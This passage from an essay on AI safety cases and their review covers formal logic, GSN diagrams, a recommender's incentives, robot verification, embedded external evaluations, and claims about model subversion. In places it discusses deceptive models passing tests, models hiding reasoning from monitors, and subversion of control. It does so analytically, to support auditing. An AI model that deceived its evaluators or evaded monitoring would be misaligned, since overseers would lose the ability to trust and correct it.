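Experiments on security diagrams come closer, but their results differ. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave two groups the same diagrams of possible attacks, with risks marked as symbols for one group and as text for the other. The groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with symbols took 23% less time per task. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report earlier experiments in which master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. Security risk models describe attacks and their consequences, so neither result shows how well people can follow a chain of reasoning.

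Two experiments tested whether people can tell when a formal statement is wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, sets of temporal logic rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether each set would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right only 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on valid sets than on invalid ones.

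*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true at that point in the program. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

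These results are worrying for anyone who wants reviewers to approve a list of formal premises. Neither experiment used safety arguments, but if the 49% figure carried over to safety cases, and a reviewer's judgements of different premises were independent, the reviewer would catch both of two false premises only about a quarter of the time.

### Who loses access, and who relaxes

Graydon notes that software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not. At an AI company, the people who cannot follow a formal argument might include the executive who approves a release and the operations staff who later change how people use the model. They could break one of the argument's assumptions without knowing it was there. Formalisation would make the system less safe if this caused more errors than the proof checker found, but nobody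 has measured either number.

Rushby did not want to replace GSN, and a developer could keep an ordinary version beside the formal one. Someone would have to update both versions whenever the system changed, and an auditor would have to check that they still matched. Some companies may not think this is worth the effort. Graydon reports that some industrial partners of Haley and colleagues wanted to skip the formal outer part of their security arguments.

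Reviewers may also become less careful once they know that software has checked an argument. They might assume that a correct proof means the system is safe. Rushby expected instead that machine-checking the logic would free experts to spend more time on the parts that need judgement. Both effects are plausible, but no experiment seems to have tested either one for safety cases. The two studies of formal statements do not settle the question, because they measured how people judged the statements, not how a passed check affected reviewers. A direct test would give two groups the same argument containing several informal fallacies, tell only one group that a proof checker had approved the logic, and count how many fallacies each group found.

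### Language models as reviewers

Unlike a proof checker, a language model can respond to what the words in a safety case mean, so it might detect that Desert Bank is not on a riverbank. It can also read quickly, which matters because a safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested four models as reviewers of GSN safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into logical rules that link each criterion to possible problems and remedies, then used these rules to write the models' instructions. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them.

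The models found some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist and sometimes gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the reviews. Newer models may do better, but scores of this kind would not show whether they find the important fallacies, because a review can be coherent and informative about several small faults and still miss the false assumption on which the whole argument depends.

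Language models can look for informal fallacies that a logic checker cannot detect, but how reliably they find them is unknown. Researchers could measure this by giving models pairs of arguments that are identical except that one contains an informal fallacy, then counting the fallacies they miss and the sound arguments they reject. Greenwell and colleagues planned similar trials with students and professional engineers to see whether their list of fallacies made reviewers more accurate.

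### Learning from the shape of an argument

Another approach uses graph neural networks, which learn from a diagram's connections as well as its text. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained these networks for two tasks.

The first task was to predict which boxes in a safety case are linked. On cases written by people, the networks rated a real link above a false one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a tool could help authors find a link they forgot to draw. But it learns to predict the links authors usually draw, whether or not they are justified. If many authors cite unit tests as evidence that a program will meet its deadlines, it will predict that link.

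In the second task, the networks had to tell cases written by people from cases written by GPT-4o. They scored about 0.94 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. An auditor could use the networks to pick out machine-written arguments for closer reading.

That score calls for caution for two reasons. First, the GSN diagrams included 217 cases written by GPT-4o but only seven written by people, although another 39 human-written cases used a different tree format. Second, the original machine-written cases had text but no links, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add links for their study. This extra step may partly explain the unusual link patterns they report in these cases.

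Neither task is meant to test whether an argument is good or logically valid. The classifier can flag a good argument written by a language model, and a bad argument written by a person can have an ordinary shape.

### Asking for objections and recording them

BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other products, found many errors without a proof checker or a language model by changing the question it asked its engineers. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes six safety cases that the company prepared for the same product between 2010 and 2016. Each used both GSN and a Bayesian network, and each satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, the engineers added a method called eliminative argumentation to GSN, which required them to record every reason they could think of why the system might be unsafe and then try to eliminate each one.

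This turned up more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change. When asked whether people followed this rule, they said yes, but when asked if they could think of a time when somebody had not, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a way to report it.

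The company had no control group, and a fresh look at the product by any method might have found some of the same problems. But the explanation is plausible, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an earlier experiment that tested whether notation affects the structure of the argument people write. Hobbs later described the result as "some evidence" that GSN encourages this bias.

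Once people have raised objections, somebody has to keep track of them. In Assurance 2.0, the status of a defeater determines whether the claim it challenges counts as supported, so an auditor needs to know who settled each defeater and why. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this. They drew up 16 requirements from 46 papers and their own experience, and grouped them under six questions. A card for the problem with "aligned" might look like this:

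| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the objection? | "Aligned" means "passed our tests" in one premise and "shares our goals" in another |
| Who raised it? | An outside reviewer who has worked on tests for deception |
| When? | During the review of Model 7, before its release |
| Where does it apply? | The step from the test report to the claim that the model is honest when unobserved |
| Why does it matter? | A deceptive model could pass the tests, so the step could fail when the danger is greatest |
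| How will the developer deal with it? | Use two separate terms, argue for the link between them, record any remaining doubt and look again after further training |

The form also keeps the replies to each objection, including objections that the developer rejected. A later reviewer can then check whether the reason for rejecting an objection still holds for a new version of the system.

Someone using a card still has to find the objection and judge whether the answer is good enough. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems to show that the format works, but left user studies for later. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers who use the cards make better decisions.

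*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that better practice does not require new notations or tools. It warns that a safety case written only to meet a documentation requirement tends to come after the important decisions and to go unread. The same could happen to Defeater Cards if a developer filled them in after deciding to release the model.

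## Using a causal diagram as evidence in a safety audit

A causal diagram describes a system, and a safety-case diagram describes an argument about that system. A theorem about the causal diagram can serve as evidence in the safety case, but the rest of the safety case has to show that the theorem applies to the system the company actually runs.

### The recommender claim as a GSN argument

Suppose a company adopts the redesigned recommender, whose reward is the clicks predicted from its users' original preferences, and relies on the missing path through users' later opinions to show that it has no incentive to change them. The company could present this argument as follows:

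- Goal G1: The recommender has no incentive to change its users' opinions.
  - Context C1: "Incentive" means an instrumental control incentive.
  - Context C2: The causal influence diagram, and the version of the recommender it describes.
  - Strategy S1: Argument by the path theorem.
    - Justification J1: The published proof that a missing path rules out the incentive.
    - Goal G2: The diagram includes every relevant arrow.
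      - Solution Sn1: Review of the reward code and training data.
      - Solution Sn2: Experiments that change users' opinions in a simulation.
    - Goal G3: The diagram has no path from the choice of posts through users' later opinions to the reward.
      - Solution Sn3: Output of a path search.
    - Goal G4: The trained recommender optimises the reward in the diagram.
      - Solution Sn4: Tests in which different rewards favour different posts.

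The argument needs all three subgoals. Without G2, the path search may cover the wrong diagram. Without G4, the search may concern a reward that the recommender does not optimize. C1 is there to prevent equivocation, since many readers would take "no incentive" to mean that the recommender does not affect opinions.

A computer can settle only G3. Suppose the company's diagram has these seven arrows, with "predicted clicks" as the reward:

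- original opinion → prediction model
- original opinion → later opinion
- posts → later opinion
- posts → predicted clicks
- prediction model → predicted clicks
- posts → actual clicks
- later opinion → actual clicks

A program follows the arrows forwards from "posts" and reaches later opinion, predicted clicks and actual clicks. It then follows the arrows backwards from "predicted clicks" and reaches posts, the prediction model and original opinion. If a path from posts to predicted clicks went through later opinion, later opinion would be on both lists. It is only on the first, so G3 is true. The auditor can repeat the search quickly.

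G2 is harder. Suppose the company retrains its prediction model every month on its current users' clicks, and the recommender learns to maximise its reward over a whole year. This month's posts then change opinions, which change actual clicks, which change the prediction model behind next month's reward. The real system has the path, but the program will report none, because nobody drew the arrow from actual clicks to next month's model.

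To support G2, engineers can trace every input to the reward, including the data behind the prediction model. The auditor can also use a simulation to keep all the posts the same, change users' opinions in several ways, and check that every later reward stays the same. This experiment directly tests whether opinions affect the reward, but it covers only what the simulation includes. If the simulation left out the monthly retraining, the experiment would miss the path too.

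The word "relevant" in G2 narrows what the auditor has to check. The theorem depends only on directed paths, so the important omissions are arrows that would help complete a directed path from later opinions to the reward. For example, the company might have left out an election that influences both users' opinions and their clicks. Leaving it out would make an estimate of how much the posts change opinions unreliable, but the election would not create an incentive to change them.

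For G4, the auditor needs cases where the reward in the diagram and the likely alternatives would lead to different choices. For example, with the original click rates, a recommender that pursues predicted clicks will show moderate users mild posts, while one that pursues actual clicks will show them polarising posts. The auditor would have to repeat the test with many kinds of users and posts, since a recommender could make the right choice in this case for some other reason.

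The training code alone cannot establish G4, because it does not show how the company chooses among trained versions of the recommender. Suppose the company trains ten versions on predicted clicks, tries them all on real users, and keeps the one with the most actual clicks. Each version had the right reward in training, but the company has selected the one whose effect on opinions happened to bring in the most clicks.

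G4 is slightly stronger than the theorem requires. The proof does not assume an optimal policy, so the recommender doesn't have to be optimal, as long as no other objective shapes its choices.

If the auditor is certain of G3, 90% confident in G2 and 80% confident in G4, the probability that all three are true is between 70% and 80%. A better proof cannot raise that probability, so the auditor would do more good by finding out how the company chose between versions.

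### A small change to the top goal

Users and regulators probably care less about a recommender's incentives than about its effects on people. A company might therefore change the top goal to "The recommender will not change its users' opinions" and leave everything below it unchanged. The new diagram would follow GSN's syntax rules, but the argument would not support the new goal.

In the earlier example, moderate users click polarising posts at a rate of 0.6 and mild posts at 0.5, so the redesigned recommender makes these users extreme as a side effect.

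| Claim | In this example |
|---|---|
| G2: the diagram includes every relevant arrow | True, because later opinions have no effect on the reward |
| G3: there is no path through later opinions to the reward | True |
| G4: the recommender optimises the reward in the diagram | True, because it picks the posts with the higher predicted rate |
| New top goal: the recommender will not change its users' opinions | False, because polarising posts make moderate users extreme |

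All three subgoals are true and the top goal is false, so the argument is invalid.

The company could make the argument valid by adding a fourth subgoal, "The recommender changes opinions only if it has an incentive to do so." But the same example shows that this subgoal is false, so the repaired argument would be unsound.

The causal diagram could support the new goal only if no path ran from posts to later opinions. The company's diagram has an arrow directly from posts to later opinions, and any realistic diagram of a recommender would too, so the evidence has to come from measuring opinions instead.

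The company needs a goal that a trial can test, such as "The recommender raises the share of users with extreme opinions by at most one percentage point, compared with showing posts in order of date." Suppose it assigns 5,000 users to each system at random, and after six months 8% of the recommender's users have extreme opinions, compared with 5% of the other group. The difference is three points, with a margin of error of about one point, so the goal is almost certainly false.

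A good trial result would apply only to the version, users and six months tested. The theorem holds for any click rates, so it still applies when users' tastes change, as long as G2 and G4 remain true. A company that wants to reassure people about deliberate-looking manipulation and accidental harm needs both goals in its safety case, with separate evidence for each.

### Formal evidence for robot software

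Engineers have already connected formal results to safety cases for robots. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe a method that automates most of the work. It starts from a model of the robot's software in RoboChart, a diagram language in which boxes are states and arrows are transitions between them. RoboChart has a formal semantics, so programs can work out what a diagram implies. The method has four steps:

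1. An engineer rewrites each requirement using a fixed English template in a program called Kapture.
2. Software turns the result into a formal assertion.
3. One of three programs checks the assertion against the model. FDR checks which sequences of events can happen, PRISM calculates probabilities, and Isabelle is a theorem prover.
4. Software attaches the result to the matching claim in the safety case.

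Only the first step requires manual work. Yan and colleagues tried the method on four robots.

| Robot | Properties checked | Program | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | The chance of running out of power, the average number of moves before that happens, and whether the robot can avoid getting stuck | PRISM | 3 |
| Painting robot | The order of events, and which states the software can reach | FDR | 4 |
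| Underwater vehicle | The software never deadlocks, meaning that it always has a possible next step | Isabelle | 1 |
| Maintenance robot | The order of events, reachable states, no deadlock, and no endless internal activity | FDR | 4 |

Each requirement has two links. One leads back to the claim that the software meets the requirement. The other leads to a more specific claim about the method, such as "PRISM has verified this requirement", and the result becomes evidence for that claim. When engineers change the software model, they can rerun the process, and the new result replaces the old one. The safety case also records failures, but an engineer has to open the checking program to find out what went wrong.

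These links let an auditor trace a claim to a particular check, but the auditor still has to find out what the check means. In one example, a robot searches for dangerous gas and should drop a flag when it finds some. In the template, this becomes "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen", where "stop" is the gas alarm. Most readers would take this to mean that the robot will drop the flag.

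The formal check is weaker because it allows a sequence of events to end early. FDR compares the sequences that the software can produce with those that the specification allows, so software that received the alarm and then froze would pass. A separate requirement that the software never deadlocks would catch the freeze, but software that kept accepting new alarms without ever dropping the flag could pass both checks. Yan and colleagues say they chose this kind of check because they were interested in safety properties, which in this field means that nothing forbidden happens, and showing that something *will* happen needs a different check.

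The mail robot shows a gap higher up in the argument. It serves eight offices and starts with 20 units of battery charge, and its top requirement is to deliver the mail. Below this are three requirements about the battery:

- the probability of running out of power at each office is less than 0.5;
- the robot makes more than eight moves on average before running out;
- there is at least one path along which it does not get stuck.

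In a sample of the results, PRISM took 40 to 44 seconds per office to check a model with 643,972 states. But a robot with a 12% chance of running out of power at each of the eight offices would end up stranded at one of them 96% of the time, and could still satisfy all three requirements. Three correct proofs can therefore give weak support to the claim above them. This is not a flaw in the software, since Yan and colleagues aimed to test the method and present the battery as only one possible cause of failed deliveries.

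The method also assumes that engineers already have a suitable formal model of the software, and does not cover how to make one. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the RoboChart diagram matches the robot, just as G2 needs evidence that the causal diagram matches the recommender.

A company could automate G3 in the same way, so that each change to the causal diagram triggered a new path search. But if the engineers changed the recommender and forgot to update the diagram, the safety case would keep showing a result that was correct for the old version. The software would also need to mark the evidence for G2 and G4 as out of date whenever anyone changed the reward, the training data or how the company chooses between versions.

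### What outside auditors can see in late 2026

An auditor needs the reward code and the training data to check G2. Checking G4 also requires knowing how the company trained and selected its model. Outsiders have rarely had this much access to frontier AI systems. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They could test how it behaved, which is useful for G4, but they could not examine what had shaped it.

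Some evaluators have had more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received two versions of the model, the raw reasoning, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. An auditor can learn things from such answers that no test of the model would reveal, but they are the developer's own account.

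OpenAI's embedded assessments, which began in November, put some evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months there, studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A similar review of the recommender argument would audit the tests behind G4 instead of accepting their results.

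Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The length of the visits also matters. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. If a company retrained its recommender every month, an auditor's findings could be out of date by the end of a six-week visit.

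Evaluators also need to be free to report what they could not check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June report before publication. Apollo Research's agreement for the new pilot allows it to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If an auditor had never seen the recommender's reward code and could not say so, readers might assume somebody had checked G2.

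Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

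These commitments concern people, controls and dates, and don't specify how a developer should set out its safety argument. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and its first guidelines for them cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. A developer could present an argument from these safeguards in a GSN diagram or in well-organised prose without any causal model.

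### Drawing a prose argument

An auditor who receives a safety argument in prose can draw it to see what depends on what. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify particular safety claims by developers, which requires them to identify those claims first. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four, in ordinary sentences. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. To continue developing frontier AI safely, a developer must be able to claim that:

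1. training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
2. strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
3. the model never attempted it during internal deployment;
4. the developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The obvious GSN diagram has four separate subgoals under a top goal such as "It is safe to continue development, as far as subversion is concerned". This leaves out the dependence of claim 3 on claim 4. If a model could hide its reasoning, the developer might have seen no attempts either because there were none or because it missed them. Some of the evidence for claim 2 may also depend on claim 4, if the testers relied on reading the model's reasoning. GSN allows several goals to share a subgoal, so the auditor can add arrows for these dependencies and show that a single failure of monitoring could weaken three of the four claims.

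A causal influence diagram could provide evidence for claim 1. The developer would draw the training process, with the reward as the utility, and check for paths from the model's actions through its overseers' controls to that reward. As with the recommender, a missing path would not rule out subversion as a side effect, which is one reason to keep claims 2 and 3 in the argument.

Claim 1 could also mean only that training never happened to reward an act of subversion. A developer could support this weaker meaning by searching the training records for such acts, but the search might find none even though the diagram has a path that a more capable model could exploit. The auditor needs to know which meaning the developer intends before deciding whether to ask for the records, the diagram or both.
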